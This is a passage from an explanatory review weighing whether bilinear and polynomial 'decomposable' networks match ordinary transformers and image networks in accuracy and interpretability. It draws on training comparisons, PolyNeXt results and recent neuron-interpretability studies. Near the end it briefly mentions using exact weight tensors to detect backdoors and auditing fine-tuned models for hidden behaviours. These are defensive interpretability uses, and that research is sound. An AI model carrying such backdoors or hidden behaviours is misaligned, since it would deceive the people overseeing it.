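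The model with both replacements needed about 4% more batches. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about the same, so nearly all of the increase came from the attention replacement.

The comparison measured how much data each model needed to reach the same loss, but the models differed in several other ways. Bilinear attention has a second set of queries and keys. In one of the models that Riggs released, which has 18 layers and a width of 1,152, the second set adds 18 × 2 × 1,152², or about 48 million weights, roughly 10% of the model. A softmax model with 10% more weights would probably also have needed less data to reach that loss, so the 4% is probably an underestimate in this respect.

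Riggs tried differential attention as a fairer baseline, since it also uses two sets of queries and keys. Its inventors report that it needs about 36% fewer tokens than ordinary attention, but in Riggs's test it did about 100% worse. Riggs suspected the settings, the scale or a programming error, so the test didn't settle how much the extra weights helped.

Softmax attention also trained much faster because a specialised GPU kernel already existed for it. Riggs didn't write one for bilinear attention and assumed that both kinds would take equally long per step. This assumption somewhat favours bilinear attention on short texts, where the reordered calculation doesn't reduce computation, because the second score raises the multiplications per head from about 2n²d to 3n²d.

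The tuning favoured softmax because Riggs used an older version of modded-nanoGPT, a training program whose settings suit a softmax model the size of GPT-2 Small. In Riggs's first experiments, at about that size, the tensor variants did much worse. Riggs thinks the settings are a more likely explanation for the better result at 500 million parameters than tensor variants improving faster with scale. Checking this would require a broader search over settings for both kinds of model.

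The models behind the 4% figure are also not exactly decomposable, because they normalise their queries and keys. Riggs's overall estimate for bilinear attention ranges from 15% worse than softmax to 10% better. This wide range is reasonable given how many things differed, and it is more informative than the 4% figure. Riggs tried only roughly the simplest kind of polynomial attention and expects that better kinds exist.

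Larger polynomial language models have been built for homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process encrypted data without decrypting it. Models that run on such data must have a polynomial form. *PowerSoftmax* (Zimerman, Adir et al., 2024) introduces an attention variant that trains stably and that polynomials can easily approximate. It reports the first polynomial language models with more than a billion parameters, over ten times the size of earlier ones. But a polynomial that approximates another function well may have a high degree, which would make its weight tensor much harder to study than that of a bilinear layer.

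A comparison can also disadvantage the ordinary model. In *Reading Why* (2026), a small polynomial text model reached 79.0% accuracy, while a version with a GELU layer in place of the bilinear one reached 77.1%. A version with softmax attention reached 65.7%, but it was trained without the layer normalisation or learning rate that would have suited it. The paper rightly does not conclude from this result that softmax attention is worse.

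### χ-nets against ReLU networks

Dooms and colleagues write in their abstract that χ-nets "retain equal accuracy" compared with ordinary networks. Their own measurements on house numbers show a consistent gap:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Extra mistakes by the χ-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 13% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 16% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 15% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 12% |

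The three-layer χ-net was less accurate than a one-layer ReLU network, and the four-layer χ-net only matched a two-layer ReLU network. The appendix's more cautious description, near parity, is closer to the truth.

The training set-up was the same and only the depth varied. A bilinear layer needs two matrices where a ReLU layer needs one, so if the networks had equal widths, the χ-nets had about twice as many weights in their hidden layers and still did worse. Longer training may not help, because Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks improved with more passes through the data, while χ-nets sometimes didn't. Training a language model on 6% more text can make up for a 6% loss in data efficiency, but not when data is limited and repeating it no longer helps.

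### Polynomial networks on ImageNet

Vision researchers have worked on networks without activation functions for longer, and with more computing power. They usually test on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Earlier polynomial networks without activation functions reached 65% to 70% accuracy. *Multilinear Operator Networks* (Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues, 2024) introduced MONet, which reached 77.0% with 10 million parameters and 81.3% with 33 million. Its basic layer multiplies two linear maps of the input and adds one of them back, so it can also pass on linear information.

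Whether MONet is on par with modern networks, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, depends on which networks it is compared with. The smaller version nearly matched ResNet-50, a standard older network with 25 million parameters and 77.2% accuracy. But ConvFormer-S18, a newer network with ordinary activation functions, reaches 83.0% with 27 million parameters.

*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) closed this gap with PolyNeXt. Its MLPs are bilinear layers with added normalisation. Its convolutions multiply the outputs of two filters of different sizes, and its attention raises each score to the fourth power instead of using softmax. The paper compares PolyNeXt with ConvFormer, which uses convolutions, and CAFormer, which combines convolutions with attention. Speeds in the table are in images per second on the same graphics card.

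| Type and size | Accuracy, PolyNeXt | Accuracy, standard | Speed, PolyNeXt | Speed, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolution, 26–27M | 83.9% | 83.0% | 1,032 | 2,325 |
| convolution, 40M | 84.7% | 84.1% | 657 | 1,369 |
| convolution, 57M | 84.9% | 84.5% | 474 | 975 |
| with attention, 26M | 84.3% | 83.6% | 917 | 1,807 |
| with attention, 39–41M | 84.9% | 84.5% | 580 | 1,019 |
| with attention, 56–57M | 85.2% | 85.2% | 447 | 761 |

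With the same training images and about the same number of weights, PolyNeXt was at least as accurate as each model it was paired with. But its lead shrank as the models grew, and it processed only 44% to 59% as many images per second. The small versions also used 23% to 29% more arithmetic. Most of the slowdown comes from stacking many narrow layers, which PolyNeXt does because polynomial networks benefit from depth.

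Wang and colleagues were more careful than most about tuning. Their networks lost only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of accuracy when trained with ConvFormer's optimiser, whereas ConvFormer's accuracy fell to about 6% with theirs. In their best-controlled test, they put their convolution and attention layers into CAFormer, kept its training recipe, and matched the number of arithmetic operations and weights. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. So, at least for image classification, replacing these activation functions and softmax need not reduce accuracy.

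The main PolyNeXt models still aren't polynomials, because they normalise each image's activations separately. Wang and colleagues also trained versions that use fixed averages instead, as χ-nets do. These versions use only additions and multiplications, so they are exactly polynomial. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.3% for the smallest convolutional model, from 80.9% to 78.0% for the smallest attention model, and from 83.9% to 82.7% for the 26-million-parameter convolutional model, which is only 0.3 points below ConvFormer-S18. The attention model lost the most, probably because its attention weights no longer add up to exactly one for each image.

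These networks are also much more complicated than the ones researchers have decomposed. A small PolyNeXt model recognises house numbers with 98.1% accuracy, well above the 86.5% of the best χ-net, which was given noisy greyscale versions of the images. But the PolyNeXt model has 48 layers of multiplication, so even without normalisation its polynomial degree could reach 2⁴⁸, about 281 trillion. The three-layer χ-net had a maximum degree of eight and turned out to be nearly quadratic. No network has yet combined PolyNeXt's accuracy with the χ-net's readability.

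### Where the cost comes from

The compounding growth that makes normalisation necessary in deep bilinear networks also affects the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. For a hidden unit that computes a · b, the gradient with respect to a is b. If a and b are both 100, each receives a gradient a hundred times larger than an active ReLU would pass on, and the next update may be far too large. The unit learns very slowly if both are 0.01, because the gradients are then a hundred times smaller than the ReLU's.

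Wang and colleagues controlled this by multiplying each layer's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, which starts smaller for deeper layers. After training, they can merge the number into the layer's weights, so it doesn't affect the algebra. A common alternative that starts at 1 reduced accuracy by 12.8 points. The networks also needed smaller batches, and a constant rate of dropout (randomly switching off activations during training) made the calculation break down. With these precautions, they trained networks of nearly 200 layers. Much of the drawback of multiplication can therefore be extra tuning, which is done once, rather than a permanent loss of accuracy.

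Growing products can't fully explain why SwiGLU beats bilinear layers in language models, though, because an open SwiGLU gate multiplies in almost the same way. A more likely reason is that SwiGLU can close its gates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found most gates closed at any given token, which lets the model use different units for different inputs. A bilinear unit is near zero only when one of its two weighted sums is. In PolyNeXt, however, adding GELU to one of the two multiplied branches in the convolutions lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a closed gate also blocks the gradient to the other branch. Which effect matters more may depend on the rest of the network and what its designers tuned it for.

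The likely problem with bilinear attention heads is that they spread their weight too widely. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and every irrelevant token has a score of 1. Softmax gives the relevant token about 8,100 (e⁹) times the weight of an irrelevant one. A bilinear head multiplies two scores, so if both take these values, the ratio is only 100. The table shows the relevant token's share of the total weight.

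| Irrelevant tokens | Softmax | Bilinear | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 9% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 1% | 50% |

A softmax head can concentrate its attention by making all its scores larger. Doubling them would raise its share in the last row to more than 99.9% but leave the other two columns unchanged. A bilinear head has to move the irrelevant scores towards zero, or give its two scores opposite signs for some tokens so that their contributions partly cancel.

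The fourth power does about as well as softmax here. This fits the results for PolyNeXt, where replacing the attention function with softmax changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. However, PolyNeXt's attention layers compare at most 196 image patches, so the test doesn't cover long inputs. Higher powers also raise the degree of the polynomial to be analysed. Before normalisation, the output of a head has degree nine with fourth-power attention, compared with five for bilinear attention.

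### Why these results may not carry over to large models

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. This claim rests mainly on training comparisons by Shazeer, Pearce and colleagues, and Riggs, who used models of at most about 500 million parameters and mostly measured loss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that the restriction to bilinear transformers would be most limiting if these models performed worse, because developers would then have no reason to adopt them at scale.

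Loss is an average over tokens, and predicting most tokens doesn't require difficult reasoning or a good memory. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on recalling an exact detail from much earlier in the text, such as a phone number. If a model's probability for those tokens fell from 0.9 to 0.1, it would have nearly lost the ability, but its average loss would rise by only 0.002. That is a sixth of the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers in Shazeer's experiment. Two models with almost equal losses could therefore differ a great deal on a task that needs many correct steps in a row, because one failed step can spoil the answer.

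The texts were also short, at 256 tokens for the TinyStories models and 512 for Shazeer's. If bilinear attention tends to spread its weight, that would matter more in longer texts, and its rank limit applies only to longer texts. None of the three comparisons covers reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning after pre-training. It could work as well on a bilinear model as on any other, or it could expose the instability that Wang and colleagues had to control.

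The ranking of layers can also change with model size. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with a squared ReLU in models from 4 to 30 billion parameters. The gap widened with size and reached 1% of the training loss, which would be 0.02 at a loss of 2. That is more than the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers in either Shazeer's or Pearce and colleagues' experiments. *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) reports that one new kind of MLP layer worked well at 128 million parameters but failed at 370 million, because the proportions of its parts became unbalanced as the model grew. Bilinear attention, by contrast, looked much better in the larger models in Riggs's experiments, but two sizes with unequal tuning aren't enough to extrapolate from. Riggs left measuring scaling laws, which would show how the gap changes with size, to future work.

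## Do people understand these networks better?

The drawbacks of training a decomposable network would be easier to accept if people understood the result better. Whether they do depends on what "interpretable" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways. It can mean exact algebra, where the network equals a sum of terms calculated from its weights. It can mean readable components, which a person can describe. Or it can mean useful explanations, which let someone predict what the network will do with a new input, or change its behaviour as intended.

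Exactness, readability and control can each occur without the others. The 134 million coefficients of a 512-wide bilinear layer describe it exactly, but nobody can read them. People can read an SAE feature for French text, though the SAE reproduces the activations only approximately. A steering vector can reliably change a model's behaviour even if nobody knows why it works.

Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. Neither guarantees that a reader learns anything. They note that calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial, and that "mathematical simplicity does not guarantee human understanding".

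### From exact terms to useful explanations

Any network built only from additions and multiplications can provably be decomposed into terms. The case for decomposable networks also depends on three other claims: a few terms account for most of what the network does, a person can say what each of them means, and someone who knows these meanings can predict or change the network's behaviour. Whether these claims hold depends on what training produces, so they can be true of one network and false of another.

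A few readable terms were enough to explain how networks classify handwritten digits, but Greenblatt's long tail of heuristics suggests that explaining language models would take many more. Most of the evidence that these explanations are useful comes from small networks, such as those used for the adversarial masks and the hidden-rule experiment.

### Too many terms to read

Writing a layer as an exact sum of terms doesn't help people much if the sum is too long to read. Advocates can reply that nobody has to read all of it, because a single prediction depends on far fewer terms than the layer contains.

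The closest test with people used much simpler models. In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) built polynomial classifiers on named features. One distinguished 200 bird species using 278 attributes, such as beak shape and wing colour, that an ordinary image network had detected. The quadratic part of the model is a sum of terms λ(u·x)², as in an eigendecomposition, but the model learns these terms directly during training.

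Dubey and colleagues recruited 150 people for each experiment. Each person studied eight bird images with explanations of the model's choice between two species. They then saw only the explanations for five new images and guessed which species the model had chosen for each. The researchers kept only people whose first guess was right and scored them on the other four.

| Explanation | Correct guesses |
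|---|---|
| polynomial with pairs of attributes | 71% |
| linear model | 67% |
| LIME, a linear approximation of a neural network | 65% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The lead over the linear model is small (p = 0.04), but it suggests that pairwise terms don't confuse people and may help them.

Dubey and colleagues, however, multiplied out the squared terms and showed participants the largest contributions of single attributes and pairs of attributes. Participants therefore read entries of an interaction matrix with named rows and columns. The decomposition kept the model small enough to train, but its squared terms weren't part of the explanation participants saw.

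People also did best with seven terms, about three of which were pairs, and did worse with more. The 278 attributes form about 38,500 pairs, and a sparse version of the model that still performed well kept 6% of them, or about 2,300. Seven terms can help someone guess between two species for one image, but they don't explain how the whole classifier works.

### Ambiguous components and hand-picked examples

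Even a short list doesn't help if its entries have no single meaning, like the "swim" eigenvector that also responded to putting on clothes. Pearce and colleagues avoided this problem in their negation circuit by taking directions from an SAE, but the explanation then depends on the SAE's dictionary, which may change from one training run to the next.

The published examples also come from people who hoped the method would work. Pearce and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked their negation circuit, though they also report the hidden-rule experiment and average correlations over many features. The correlations measure how well a few eigenvectors describe a feature, not whether anyone can interpret those eigenvectors. Two eigenvectors could reproduce an activation almost perfectly and still look like noise to a reader.

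A fairer test would pick components at random, have one person or model describe them, and have another use only the descriptions to predict where each component is active in new text. Pearce and colleagues did not run this kind of test on their eigenvectors, nor did Dooms and colleagues on χ-nets. Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate PolySAE's feature pairs, but without a baseline of pairs that don't interact.

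### The missing comparison

Good scores would still not show that bilinear networks are easier to understand than other networks. That would require an equally thorough analysis of an ordinary network. Pearce and colleagues did not look for their negation circuit in an ordinary model. Dooms and colleagues compared the accuracy of χ-nets and ReLU networks, but not how easy they are to understand.

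Nema and colleagues came closest, by removing abilities from both bilinear and ReLU networks, but the networks were small and the tasks had an algebraic structure that suits multiplication. The area has also had little outside scrutiny. Tarasov and colleagues found no earlier interpretability survey that covers it.

A proper comparison could use a bilinear model and a SwiGLU model that have the same loss on the same text. Two teams, or two sets of AI agents, would get equal time to study them with whatever tools suit each model. They would then predict the models' behaviour on prompts they had never seen. A third model with random weights would be a useful control, because a method that seems to explain the random model as well as the trained ones can't be detecting anything the trained models learned.

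### Readable neurons in ordinary networks

Such a comparison became more important in late 2026, when several researchers reported that the neurons of ordinary language models are much easier to read than most of the field had thought. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a SwiGLU model, have one main job. (Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation.) About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

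The new estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise because neurons branch out from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

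In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, then scored the descriptions in a way that bilinear eigenvectors have not been scored. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely mentions a given neuron's topic, such as Colorado. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

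*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both contexts, although they are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

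These findings weaken one argument for special architectures, that nobody can interpret ordinary MLP layers. Architecture still matters, according to Cammarata. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. Ordinary design improvements raised the share to at least 99% without changing the network's size or training data. But their designers wanted to help deep layers learn better, and the improvements did not rely on exact algebra.

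The findings also suggest another way to study bilinear networks, by describing the hidden units directly instead of computing eigenvectors that mix them. Removing the gate's activation function may make this harder, because two negative weighted sums then give the same output as two positive ones. Each pole of a bilinear unit therefore covers two kinds of input, possibly unrelated.

### How do readable units combine?

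Knowing what each neuron does still leaves open how they produce a prediction together. A November 2026 reply to the Goodfire work, by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need. For each token, the test kept only the most active neurons and allowed the loss to rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

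| Model family | Sizes | Neurons per token, smallest model | Neurons per token, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 | 170,000 |

A prediction that needs 286,000 neurons is hard to follow even if every one of them has a clear job.

Bilinear layers have an advantage here because their weights fix the joint effect of every pair of earlier units. But an explanation that lists a coefficient for every pair is long. If 1,000 earlier units are active, a bilinear layer combines them in 500,500 pairs, counting each unit paired with itself.

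Many of these coefficients may also be accidental, because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep all features separate. Transformer Circuits Thread notes that this can make a computation hard to interpret even when its features are readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Tensor transformers also have a residual stream, so an exact expansion of their weights would include the accidental coefficients.

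Researchers can also study combinations in ordinary networks. Tigges and colleagues trace how earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how its output affects later ones. Goodfire describes parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components and requires that any combination of the unnecessary ones be removable. It works on any architecture, so decomposing weights doesn't require a special network.

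Explanations tested on ordinary text may fail on unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares the neuron results with the original hopes for mechanistic interpretability, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. An exact weight tensor covers unseen inputs by construction, so tensor similarity could help detect a backdoor without its trigger.

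Ordinary neurons, though, have already been used for a wider range of practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to steer models about as well as trained methods do. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

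### Exact Shapley values

Some benefits of exact algebra don't require anyone to interpret a component. One example is the Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the input features. For any set S of features, let V(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others take random values from the data distribution. The Shapley value of feature i is the increase in V when i is added to the set, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

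With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is NP-hard, so people usually estimate them. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gave the first exact algorithm for tensor networks of any shape. The algorithm stores the weights of all the sets in one tensor network and the values V(S) in another, then joins the two. For tensor trains, in which the small tensors form a chain, the running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, given enough parallel processors.

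Marzouk and colleagues also applied their results to binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for these networks is tractable if the width is fixed, but remains hard if only the depth is fixed.

These theorems don't transfer directly to bilinear networks. Marzouk and colleagues use tensors with one axis per input feature and a position on that axis for each value the feature can take, whereas the tensor of a bilinear network has one axis per factor in a product.

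For one output of a single bilinear layer, however, the calculation is short. Suppose the inputs are independent and have mean zero. Feature j joins before feature i in half of all orders, so i receives half of the cross term 2Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. It also receives its own squared term minus that term's average. Adding these up gives

φᵢ = xᵢ(Qx)ᵢ − Qᵢᵢ · Var(xᵢ)

which takes one multiplication of a matrix by a vector instead of a sum over 2ⁿ sets.

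For the layer that computes x₁x₂, the input (3, 4) gives an output of 12, and each feature has a Shapley value of 6. The function 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ gives the same output and the same Shapley values for this input. The Shapley values are exact in both cases, but they don't show whether the features were multiplied or added.

### Test beds and high-stakes tasks

Decomposable networks could also be worth building even if they don't replace the largest models. Riggs has urged researchers who already study small models to use tensor transformers, which they can analyse with exact linear algebra. These researchers already accept a gap between their models and the largest ones, and a bilinear MLP differs from a SwiGLU MLP by only one activation function. Riggs argues that if a theory can't explain even a tensor transformer, the researcher is missing something fundamental.

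Critics can answer that such a test bed leaves out things that matter in ordinary models, such as closed gates. Riggs also expects larger differences in attention, because attention patterns are less sparse without softmax.

Small models may also lack the behaviour that most urgently needs explaining. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The update isn't about tensor networks, but testing a method on a tensor transformer with 500 million parameters probably can't show whether it would detect this unwritten reasoning.

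*Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* argues that for high-stakes tasks that need high reliability, such as driving a car, a smaller network that people fully understand could be preferable to a more capable one that they don't. An unreliable model is good enough for writing mathematical proofs that people can check, because failures do little harm. Riggs hopes that demand for networks that people understand might draw investment away from unreliable general-purpose AI.

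Simple polynomials already work well for some narrow tasks. On a credit-risk dataset with 23 features, Dubey and colleagues' pairwise model and a neural network both scored 0.794, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pairwise model did worse at predicting the type of forest cover, with 77% accuracy compared with 97% for the neural network. A later version reached 94%, but it used terms for triples of features and first passed each feature through small neural networks.

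The inputs to these models were already meaningful quantities. A self-driving car receives pixels, and recognising objects in them takes a deep network, which researchers can't yet fully understand. Riggs reports that he has not yet managed to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, so he can't yet present such models as a safe alternative. He sees this as a reason to solve the easier, exactly decomposable case first, though critics can take it as evidence that activation functions and softmax were never the main obstacle.
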